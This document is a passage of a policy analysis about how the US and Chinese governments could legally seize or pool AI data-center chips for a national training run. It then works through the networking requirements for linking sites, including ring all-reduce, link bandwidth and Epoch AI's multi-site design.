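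A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The new condition would do little to slow a determined president, who can declare a national emergency himself by proclamation.

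### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government came close to testing Title I on an AI developer in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted all AI contracts to permit any lawful use. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, and threatened to invoke the Act if he refused.

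Before the deadline, Rozenshtein argued that the legal answer depended on exactly what Hegseth demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was certain to win, while Rozenshtein thought the allocation clause's breadth favored the government. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, it would more clearly be demanding a new product. Agencies have claimed that firms must accept orders for things they do not normally make, but Baker found no clear basis for that in the Act.

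Two other doctrines would help a company that resisted retraining. Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find vast powers in ambiguous statutes, and Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used that doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. The company could also claim that the First Amendment protects its training choices as speech, though that claim is unsettled.

Hegseth never issued the order. Shortly before the Friday deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The dispute therefore produced no ruling on what Title I can require of an AI developer.

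A demand for raw computing time would have a stronger legal basis than either of the demands Rozenshtein considered, because cloud companies already sell it on standard terms. But if the state had no training team or software of its own, it would have to order a developer to train a model to government specifications. That looks much more like a demand for a new product, and it also raises the speech question. How much the government can obtain by priority order therefore depends partly on how many capable engineers it can hire.

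Rozenshtein expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. He also thought the threat might work without the government winning in court. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and most cloud companies would presumably rather negotiate a price than fight their largest regulator.

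On November 20 Trump announced that American companies would not be allowed to build data centers abroad. América TeVé's *Trump amaga con sanciones a empresas de EEUU* reported that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials. Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions* quoted him as then adding that companies could build abroad but would face "a tremendous tax." The same week, his administration issued new limits on remote access to advanced American chips. A ban on building abroad would put more future chips within easy reach of American courts and agencies, but neither the ban nor the remote-access limits would let the government use chips it does not own.

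### Requisition and the steel mills

The Defense Production Act no longer lets the president requisition data centers, meaning forcibly take them or the use of them, though some writing on AI assumes it does. Title II once granted this power, but Congress let it expire on June 30, 1953, and repealed the title in 2009. The mistake is easy to make because the Act's opening lines still list requisition among its purposes and its table of contents still includes Title II. H.R. 7688 would add to the confusion by renumbering the title on financial incentives as Title II.

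Without a statute, a president would have to rely on his own constitutional authority, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). On April 8, 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed in charge on the government's behalf. The owners sued at once, and on June 2 the Court ruled for them by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

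Truman could have used the requisition power in Title II, but his lawyers argued that its procedure was too slow for the crisis. That power has since lapsed, so a president who wanted to take control of data centers today could not use it.

Justice Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He reasoned that a president is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, weaker when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. A rated order for computing time puts the president in the strongest position. Seizing a data center outright would probably put him in the weakest, because Congress once granted that power and then withdrew it. A government lawyer could reply that the 2009 repeal only removed a title that had been out of force for 56 years, and so does not show what Congress thought about seizure. Even if a court agreed, the president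 would still need a constitutional basis for the taking, which the Korean War had not provided.

The steel case took 55 days from seizure to final judgment. A trial judge ruled against Truman after three weeks, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued. An unlawful seizure of data centers might therefore last for weeks. Even if training started on the day of the seizure, a defeat on day 55 would stop a 100-day run just over halfway through. In practice, preparing the sites would take most of those 55 days.

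Other statutes do allow seizures or controls of various kinds, but none fits a data center well.

| Source of power | When it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service law (50 U.S.C. 3816) | After a firm refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress authorized for the armed forces | The firm's plant or other facility |
| Wartime plant provision of the military code | War, or when war is imminent, after a similar refusal | Plants that can make weapons or necessary military supplies |
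| Communications Act, section 706 (47 U.S.C. 606) | For wire networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Use or control of communications facilities |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Transactions in property with a foreign interest |
| Federal condemnation of land | When Congress has authorized the purpose | Land and buildings |

The Selective Service provision is the most promising because it does not depend on war. But the government would have to persuade a court that computing time counts as an article or material, though it looks much more like a service. The wartime plant provision has a similar weakness, although a court might interpret "necessary supplies" generously during a war.

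The Communications Act would be more useful for taking control of the fiber-optic links between sites than of the chips. The emergency economic powers let a president block a foreign tenant's use of American chips, which might free some capacity. They do not let him confiscate an American company's property, and they let him confiscate foreign property only during an armed conflict or after an attack. The government could use condemnation to take the building at Abilene, but perhaps not Oracle's racks of chips inside.

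A president who wanted possession of the chips would therefore do best to ask Congress for a new law. Congress can act quickly when it agrees. In July 1918 it authorized the takeover of the telephone and telegraph companies, and the government took control about two weeks later. A new law would remove the objection that defeated Truman. But it would also alert foreign governments, whereas a handful of rated orders might stay private until displaced customers complained.

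### What the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use, but requires it to pay just compensation. If a statute authorizes the seizure, an owner who thinks the payment is too low normally sues for more money afterwards, while the government keeps the property.

Just compensation usually means fair market value, based on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. For temporary use, the starting point is market rent. An owner could claim more if the government took over a whole business. In 1942 the Army took a laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years, leaving the owner unable to serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that compensation could include the lost value of those customer relationships as well as rent. A small cloud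 company whose only large site went into the pool could make the same argument. It would be harder for Amazon to make, because Amazon could serve many displaced customers from other sites.

The government does not have to pay for a price rise that its own demand caused. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat the government requisitioned in 1942, after its need for tugs had driven up their price. In a chip takeover, owners could claim the 30 percent increase in rental prices caused by ordinary customers' demand in 2026, but probably not a further jump that followed the announcement of the pool.

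Tenants could fare much worse than owners. In the First World War the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. In 1931 the Court sided with International Paper, which had lost the water that powered its mill when the government requisitioned a power company's electricity, because International Paper held a property right in the water itself. OpenAI's claim for a seized site would likewise depend on whether it held a property right or only a contract. A lease of particular machines might count as property, but a promise of a set amount of computing per month probably would not.

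These lawsuits would do little to delay a pool. The tugboat's owner waited seven years for the Supreme Court's decision, and the government had the tug throughout.

### Railroads, ships and airliners

The legal step in the 1917 railroad takeover took two days. Congress had authorized wartime seizure of transport the year before. President Wilson issued his proclamation on December 26, and federal control began on December 28. The railroads had already spent eight months trying to coordinate voluntarily, but they had little reason to give up profitable traffic to rivals. Federal agencies had also put priority tags on so much freight that the tags no longer showed which shipments were urgent. Agencies that all issued rated orders for the same chips would create the same problem.

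The railroads did not immediately move more freight after the government took legal control of them. In January 1918, during severe weather, the government closed factories across the eastern states for several days to save coal and clear the congested lines. Traffic recovered over the following months as the Railroad Administration shared terminals and sent trains by the shortest route regardless of owner. Congress did not settle the compensation formula until March 1918, when it based payments on each railroad's average income over three earlier years. Federal control lasted until 1920 and cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

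The United States took control of its merchant fleet in the Second World War without replacing the operators. A 1936 law already let the government requisition American ships in a national emergency. President Roosevelt created the War Shipping Administration in February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor, and in April it requisitioned the country's ocean-going merchant fleet. Private shipping lines kept running the vessels as the government's agents. This is probably the best model for data centers, since the government has no spare workforce able to run ten large AI campuses. However, most of the wartime growth in American shipping came from new vessels, not better use of requisitioned ones.

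Ships and freight cars are easier to pool than chips. A requisitioned freighter could carry Army cargo on its next voyage, and a boxcar could run on any railroad's standard track. Clusters that different firms designed for their own software may need weeks or months of work before they can train one model together. The historical record is good evidence of how quickly the government can gain legal control, but weak evidence of how soon a training run could begin.

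The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, created in the early 1950s, avoids most of the legal delay by settling terms in advance. Airlines promise aircraft and crews for military emergencies, and in return they can compete for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo contracts. When the military activates part of the fleet, the airlines have roughly 24 to 48 hours to provide the aircraft, and their own crews keep flying them. The government has activated the fleet three times: for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when it called up only 18 aircraft.

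A similar reserve for computing could specify which clusters each company would release, at what price, and how quickly it would have to move its customers. Tenants would know from the start that they might lose the capacity, so they could demand lower rent. The main doubt is whether companies would join. Airlines value peacetime military business, but federal computing contracts are small compared with what AI developers pay.

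If the companies had to plan the reserve together, they would also need protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Title VII provides for this by allowing voluntary agreements among firms for national defense, but the procedure is slow. An agency that has no rules for such agreements must publish the rules at least 30 days before they take effect, then give seven days' notice of any meeting to draft an agreement. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Trump invoked this part of the Act for munitions makers in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the responsible Pentagon official had been working toward an agreement since around September 2025.

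A state that went through this procedure before a crisis could also use the time to test shared software and install links between the chosen sites. Much of the delay in pooling would then come before any decision to leave an AI agreement, so other countries would have a shorter breakout time in which to respond.

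## Taking control of the chips in China

Once China's government decides to mobilize, its officials can take over a private data center and use it, a power that an American president lacks. But formal mobilization is normally public, so it would alert rivals. Beijing can also get a lot from companies without any legal order, and would probably start that way if it wanted to prepare a training run quietly.

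### What the mobilization law allows

China's legislature passed the National Defense Mobilization Law in 2010 and adopted a broad revision on August 28, 2026, which took effect on October 1. The new text, which the Communist Party website 党建网 reprinted in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), defines mobilization as converting economic and social strength into defense strength in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests".

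The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country. The president then issues the order, and the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission carry it out. The Standing Committee normally meets about every two months, but it can meet sooner. In July 2023 it announced a special session one day and removed the foreign minister the next. If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the State Council and the Commission can start mobilization measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so.

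Beijing could do all of this without a war. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, told a US congressional commission that the system also covers non-war emergencies. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks the revision makes Beijing more likely to use the law short of war, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. The 2010 law already required only a threat, so the main change is the added reference to development interests, which China's National Defense Law has included since 2020. Beijing could plausibly argue that a foreign chip embargo, or a rival's lead in AI, threatens those interests.

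After the state decides to mobilize, governments at county level and above can expropriate or requisition civilian resources if stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍*, a Taiwanese news report, identifies this as Article 63 of the new law. The April draft, in NPC Observer's *中華人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use. That clearly includes data centers, and because it covers use as well as ownership, officials could take rented chips without first deciding whether the owner or the renter has the stronger claim.

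Under the draft, the army, armed police or militia submits a request, and the local government takes the property, registers it and gives the holder a receipt. A civilian laboratory that wanted chips for a training run would therefore need a military sponsor. The government can have the property modified for military use, which would presumably cover new network equipment, but must return it afterwards in working order.

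Requisition takes only the use of property, which would be enough for a 100-day run, whereas expropriation takes ownership. The draft covered only requisition, and the legislature added expropriation in the final version. The power was not new to Chinese law, although its addition drew much attention abroad. The English text in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already provided for fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses from "expropriation or requisition".

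The mobilization draft offered the same standard of compensation for direct losses and for property that was destroyed or beyond repair, but it did not define a direct loss. Damaged chips would count, and lost rent from displaced tenants might. The value of customers who never came back probably would not count, although the US Supreme Court recognized that kind of loss in the *Kimball Laundry* case.

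The Civil Code gives the state a weaker basis for taking chips. Article 245 allows requisition for urgent needs such as disaster relief and epidemic control, and requires the state to return the property and compensate for loss or damage. But training an AI model has little in common with those emergencies, and officials must also act under powers and procedures in another law.

Chinese law can also compel people to work, whereas the American Defense Production Act leaves workers free to resign. Under the draft law, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 had to perform defense service during a mobilization, and the age limits did not apply to people with special technical skills. Defense service meant supporting military operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep order. The government would have to classify AI training as support for military operations, but few engineers would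 be able to challenge that classification.

A separate rule resembles the American priority order. During a mobilization, firms that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production must serve that work first. The list does not mention computing time, but it ends with "and so on", so the omission probably would not exempt a cloud company. The state can also impose controls on telecommunications, information networks and energy supply, which would help it secure fiber-optic links and electricity for the pool.

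A firm that refused requisition would first be ordered to comply by a deadline. Under the draft, the government could then force it to comply and fine it. Beijing has assured Taiwanese investors that expropriation and requisition have clear legal conditions and procedures, 联合早报 reported in *大陆修订国防动员法引台商资产疑问 国台办：会保障合法权益*. Those rules might help an owner get paid, but they are unlikely to stop a run, because China's courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party. A Chinese cloud company could not count on a ruling like the one that gave the American steel companies their mills back within two months of the seizure.

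### Computing power as a resource to mobilize

The April draft and the general provisions of the adopted law mention data, advanced technology and "emerging fields", but not computing power. Chinese experts read these terms broadly. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an interview for the military press, Xu Kui of the National Defense University included AI among the emerging fields. Li Weihai, a dean at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the new provisions extended mobilization from people, goods and money to areas such as data support, network protection and the scheduling of computing power.

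Li is a law professor whose interpretation does not bind officials, but the military press published it within a month of the law taking effect. Outside analysts had reached a similar view. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman argues that the law makes companies such as AI developers answerable to mobilization planners in peacetime. She concludes that the state can mobilize even a commercial model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

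The most useful peacetime provision may be the survey of mobilization potential, which the revision makes part of the government's regular statistics. Firms must supply accurate data, and officials must keep the results up to date. A complete survey could show Beijing who owns which chips, information that foreign analysts lack. Smuggled chips would probably be missing, since a leaked list could bring American sanctions on their owners or suppliers.

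China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has created a department to handle the daily work of mobilization, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸大修「國防動員法」 國家發改委增設「國防動員綜合司」*. The NDRC also leads the national program for locating data centers. It therefore has a central role both in planning where computing capacity goes in peacetime and in coordinating resources during a mobilization.

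Some Chinese analysts doubt that the system works well. An article by Dong Fang Hong, a defense think tank in Beijing, argued that resources remain only potential if the state cannot quickly identify and organize them, according to Domino Theory. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that China's drone industry could meet just 60 percent of wartime needs, although the country has about 70 percent of world production capacity. The shortfall came mostly from the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. Drones are a simpler case than AI clusters because they do not have to work together across several sites.

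### Influence without a formal order

Beijing's influence over companies is strongest where the state owns them. It controls the three big telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which run the long-distance fiber networks and many data centers. In 2004 the authorities rotated top executives among the rival carriers. In 2014 the government had the carriers set up a joint company, China Tower, which took over more than a million of their mobile phone towers by the end of October 2015. This is a close precedent for pooling competitors' infrastructure, but the transfer took about 15 months from China Tower's founding, even though the state ultimately owned all three carriers. Lending chips temporarily could go faster because nobody would have to value and sell them.

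Private companies are under less direct control, but the Party has organizations inside them and the state sometimes takes a small stake. In 2018 regulators shut down a joke app belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly and promised to strengthen the company's Party work and expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance publishes news and video, so both cases are better evidence of control over content than over computing equipment.

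Licensing lets the state punish a firm that refuses an informal request. Regulators stopped approving new video games in July 2021 and did not resume until April 2022, which delayed new releases by Tencent and its competitors for months. Since August 2023, AI developers have also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public.

Land and electricity matter even more for data centers. Beijing's city government banned new data centers from its central districts in 2018 and allowed only energy-efficient ones elsewhere in the city. In June 2021 Sichuan province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected bitcoin mining sites within days, as part of a national ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China hosted almost half of the world's bitcoin mining that spring, and by July it could detect none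 there. Its data for that autumn showed China with about a fifth of world mining again, apparently because some operators had gone underground. The state could probably shut down most of a dispersed industry in weeks, but a determined minority could stay hidden, and AI chips in small rooms would be similarly hard to find.

Beijing also influences which chips companies buy. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology firms to cancel orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip. Two months later, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Beijing gave these instructions without declaring a mobilization.

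Companies sometimes give up resources after only a political signal. On August 17, 2021, President Xi Jinping called on businesses and wealthy people to give more back to society. Tencent pledged 50 billion yuan, about $7.7 billion, the next day, and Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan two weeks later. Lending a cluster for 100 days might cost such a firm less than these pledges, but it would delay the firm's own models while its rivals kept training. A firm would give up its chips more readily if its competitors had to do the same.

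For a breakout, the main advantage of informal pressure is secrecy. Officials could ask a few firms to reserve capacity, finish network upgrades and share engineers before any public decision. If a firm refused, the government could order a formal mobilization. Foreign intelligence services might notice the construction or hear about the requests, but they would have no published order to cite.

### The national computing network

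China already has a program to plan data centers and connect them across the country. The NDRC and three other agencies launched the program, called "East Data, West Computing", in February 2022 to move data processing from the crowded eastern provinces to western ones with cheaper land and electricity. It designates eight hub regions, four in the west and north (Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou) and four around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu–Chongqing. It also plans ten clusters of data centers within the hubs.

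A government plan of December 2023 called for the hubs to receive more than 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. By the same date, signal delay in demonstration areas was to fall to 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within a region and 20 between hubs. Concentrating new capacity in the hubs would help a pool, because the state would have fewer and larger sites to join. The delay targets are less useful, because a link can have low delay and still carry too little data for training.

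The next stage is to let customers find and use spare capacity anywhere. In May 2025 the industry ministry called for common technical standards and rules by 2026, and for basic interconnection of public computing capacity nationwide by 2028. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the ministry was working with the three carriers on a network to sell surplus capacity, after local governments built more data centers than they could fill.

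Some connections were working before then. A national "supercomputing internet" opened in April 2024 and gave users one online marketplace for computing centers in more than ten provinces. Official media reported in August 2025 that a national platform for monitoring computing capacity had connected to ten provincial platforms. Under the ministry's timetable, a program on schedule in late 2026 would have its standards in place but need two more years to finish connecting. NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, has a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, so the effort remains a national priority.

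A working marketplace would still not combine the chips into one pool. Suppose 500 data centers each have 400 idle chips, or 200,000 in total. The platform could sell nearly all of them to customers who each need a few dozen or a few hundred chips. Each job would run at one center, so the centers would never need to exchange data. A single training run on all 200,000 chips would need every center at the same time, for months, with compatible software and constant communication among them. An official announcement that a center is "connected" may mean only that the center is listed on the platform and accepts jobs from it.

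The marketplace could help a pool indirectly. It would give officials an up-to-date list of free capacity and get operators used to taking outside work through a common system. More importantly, officials could use it to clear the largest sites. If a campus with 50,000 chips were busy with thousands of small jobs, they could free it for training by moving many of those jobs to small, scattered data centers. The state would then benefit from the small centers without including them in the run.

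### How fast Beijing could act

One argument that China could pool its chips quickly is that the government would face few obstacles. It can legally take chips within days of deciding to mobilize, the courts are unlikely to intervene, and the carriers already answer to the state. The government also has years of experience directing technology firms. If most of the useful chips are at a few dozen large sites, officials would need to deal with few managers.

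The counterargument is that Beijing relies on local governments and firms to carry out its orders, and they have their own interests. Local governments invested in data centers to attract companies and tax revenue, often against Beijing's wishes. In July 2025 Xi publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The surplus that the national network is now supposed to sell exists partly because Beijing failed to stop this building earlier.

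Giving requisition powers to county governments can also lead them to compete with each other. In February 2020, early in the coronavirus epidemic, the city of Dali requisitioned a shipment of masks passing through on the way to Chongqing. Provincial authorities ordered Dali to return the masks and punished the officials responsible. Beijing would have to give similarly firm instructions about chips, or local governments might requisition them for their own hospitals, police or favored companies.

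Firms could resist without openly refusing, by claiming that machines were broken, releasing their oldest chips, or sending weaker engineers. Even a willing firm may be unable to do what the state asks. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that technical problems forced it to return to Nvidia's for training.

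Beijing could probably gain control of a few large, well-documented sites within days or weeks. Gaining control of most of the country's chips would take much longer, because the smuggled and scattered chips are the hardest to find and local holders have the most to gain from keeping them. This delay matters more for China than for the United States, because the running example requires more than half of China's estimated domestic stock.

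*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more complete centralization. China's leading AI companies merge their research in 2026, and the state creates a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group uses about half of the country's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. The scenario is conjecture and isn't evidence of what the Chinese government will do. It illustrates an alternative to pooling dispersed chips, which is to fill one new campus, though China's limited supply of new chips would slow this.

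The United Kingdom also has a requisition power, but with much tighter time limits. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and the regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. A 100-day run would therefore need at least four sets of regulations, each with a public vote. The regulations cannot ban strikes, and courts can overturn them on human rights grounds. No British government has used these powers, and a government that wanted chips for a training run would have trouble showing that there was an emergency unless the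 country was at war or close to it.

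## Connecting the sites

A government that controls ten campuses can ship all the chips to one of them or connect the campuses with fiber-optic links. A single campus would be easier to run, because its chips could use the same kind of local network and software that companies use today. But moving the chips takes a long time and requires a site with enough spare power and cooling, so linking is usually better for large campuses.

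### Moving the chips

In the running example, nine sites would send 900,000 H100-equivalents to the tenth. OpenAI's data centers had about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, so the tenth site would need roughly one extra gigawatt. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months to process. An owner can generate power on site instead, as xAI did for the first stage of Colossus, but in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

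At Epoch AI's figure of $9 million per megawatt, the extra halls would cost about $9 billion. Their power density and cooling would also have to suit the machines, so a campus with spare power may still have nowhere suitable to put another company's racks. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws about 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, whereas many older H100 servers use air. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he does not want to build everything to one specification because power density and cooling needs change so much between chip generations.

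Chips also do no training while crews pack, ship, reinstall and test them. Installation alone can take months, as it did for CoreWeave in early 2025. xAI says it started training at Colossus 19 days after the first rack arrived, which is probably close to the best case. Testing takes time because many parts fail soon after installation. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) write in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that temperature swings also wear out transceivers, which convert signals between electricity and light.

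If each of the nine sites lost 60 days, the state would lose 54 million chip-days, more than half of the 100 million in the planned run. If the links between sites made the run 5 percent longer, it would lose only 5 million.

### How ten sites add up their gradients

In plain data-parallel training, each site finishes a step with its own gradient, and every site needs the sum of all of them. The sites could send their gradients to a central hub, but the hub would receive nine complete gradients every 10 seconds. Ring all-reduce spreads the traffic evenly by connecting the sites in a circle, with each site exchanging data only with its two neighbors.

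Suppose three sites are training a model with only three parameters. In the first round, site A sends its first number to B, B sends its second number to C, and C sends its third number to A. Each site adds the number it receives to its own number for that parameter. In the second round, each site passes on the sum it has just calculated, and the next site adds its own number. Each site now has the total for one parameter. In the last two rounds, the sites pass these totals around the circle until every site has all three.

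| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After round 1 | Third number: 3 + 9 = 12 | First number: 4 + 1 = 5 | Second number: 8 + 5 = 13 |
| After round 2 | Second total: 15 | Third total: 18 | First total: 12 |
| After round 4 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 |

With ten sites and a real model, the software cuts each gradient into ten large blocks. The sites need nine rounds to add up the blocks and nine more to distribute the totals. Each site sends a tenth of the gradient in each round, or 1.8 times the whole gradient over 18 rounds. Because fiber links carry data in both directions at once, the sites can send half of this clockwise and half counterclockwise. For N sites, the result is:

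**traffic per link in each direction = gradient size × (N − 1) / N**

The model in the running example has 10 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, its gradient is 160 terabits (trillion bits), so each link carries 144 terabits in each direction at every step. With 100 sites instead of ten, each link would carry 158 terabits, so adding sites hardly increases the traffic on any one link.

Making a site smaller does not reduce its traffic. A room with 5,000 chips must pass on the same 144 terabits as a campus with 100,000, although it contributes only a twentieth as much computing. A state would therefore do better to move groups this small to a large campus, where each would need only 5 or 6 megawatts, and use long-distance links only for its biggest sites.

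Each site also has to combine the gradients of its own chips. Nvidia describes a three-stage method called hierarchical all-reduce. The chips at each site first add up their gradients over the local network, then the sites exchange the results, and finally each site distributes the total to its chips. Only the exchange between sites uses the long-distance links.

### How fast the links must be

The required speed depends on how much of the exchange can happen while the chips are computing. If all of it could happen during the 10-second step, each link would need 14.4 terabits per second in each direction. If the chips had to wait for the exchange, and the state would accept a run at most 5 percent longer, the exchange would have to finish in half a second, and each link would need about 290 terabits per second.

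Real training falls between these two cases. Chips calculate the gradient for the model's last layers first, so the software can send that part while the chips work on the earlier layers. But each site usually processes its share of the batch in many small portions, and its gradient is not complete until it reaches the last portion. That leaves less than the full 10 seconds for overlap.

The table shows how long a run with 100 days of computing would take at different link speeds.

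| Link speed, each direction | Time per exchange | Run length with no overlap | Run length with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 24 minutes | 40 years | 39 years |
| 1 terabit per second | 2.4 minutes | 4.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 14.4 terabits per second | 10 seconds | 200 days | 100 days |
| 51.2 terabits per second | 2.8 seconds | 128 days | 100 days |
| 290 terabits per second | 0.5 seconds | 105 days | 100 days |

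The higher speeds are ordinary for long-distance fiber. Operators normally use fibers in pairs, one for each direction, and Patel and colleagues put the typical capacity of a pair at 20 to 60 terabits per second. One pair per link would be enough with full overlap, and 5 to 15 pairs would be enough without any overlap. Companies that dig a trench for fiber in an American city often lay hundreds of pairs. The running example needs only a small part of such a cable, but the fiber has to be dedicated, because a single exchange would take four hours over a 10-gigabit business internet connection.

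The sites could also divide the model by layers, with each site holding some of the layers and passing its results for every token to the next site. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on 128 H100s in two clusters. When they cut the link between the clusters to a sixteenth of full capacity, a model with 128 experts trained 49 percent faster divided by layers than with data parallelism. Data-parallel sites have to exchange gradients for every expert, so their traffic grows with the number of experts, while the traffic between layers stays the same.

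Dividing by layers would probably not help in the running example, because the batch is so large. If the model passes 20,000 numbers per token between layers, which is plausible for its size, a batch of 500 million tokens produces 160 terabits in each direction, slightly more than the 144 terabits of the ring. Li and colleagues also found that dividing by layers was more sensitive to lost data.

### Distance and lost data

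Signals take about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, and adding fiber does not reduce this delay, known as latency. In the ring described above, data travel around the circle almost twice. On a 4,000-kilometer ring this takes about 40 milliseconds, or 0.4 percent of a 10-second step. Doubling the ring's length would add another 0.4 percent. Halving the bandwidth from 290 terabits per second would add 5 percent to a run with no overlap, so bandwidth matters much more than latency.

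Latency does not seem to be the main limit for a run with 10-second steps and one exchange between sites per step, since a signal needs only 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return. Patel and colleagues, who calculated that figure, nonetheless consider the delay hard to overcome in standard training and expect latency to be the main limit in the long run. They would be right if steps lasted a fraction of a second, or if chips at different sites had to exchange data many times in each step.

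Distance slows training more when the network loses data. A sender needs at least one round trip to learn that a packet has not arrived, and then has to send it again. Li and colleagues report that Meta loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building. They simulated a job on 100,000 chips and raised the delay on each link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the delay over about 200 kilometers of fiber. Training steps took 7 percent longer when the network lost no packets and 30 percent longer when it lost 0.02 percent of them. The simulated job exchanged data layer by layer, so a job that sends fewer, larger blocks should slow down less.

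Equipment designed for short distances can also slow a long link. Li and colleagues cite an Nvidia network card that can have only 2 megabytes in transit per connection when it spreads packets over several paths. At a delay of 1,000 microseconds, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second, however fast the fiber is. Engineers can open more connections or change how the card routes packets. But they would have to find and fix such limits at every site, and the limits would differ from company to company.

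### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

The most detailed public plan for a training run across many sites is Epoch AI's 2025 design for a 10-gigawatt network in the eastern United States. It places new data centers next to 23 existing gas power plants, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them in a 4,800-kilometer ring. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips, equivalent to around 9 million H100s. In 100 days they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times the running example.

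Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each gradient exchange. The gradient is about 1,150 terabits, so each link needs 6,000 terabits per second in each direction. With a version of the ring in which the data travel around only once, sending the data takes 190 milliseconds and latency adds 24. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with computing, the run would last at most five days longer.

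Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million. About $290 million of that would go to burying the cable and buying 120 fiber pairs for the whole route, and the other $120 million to network switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1 percent to their combined cost.

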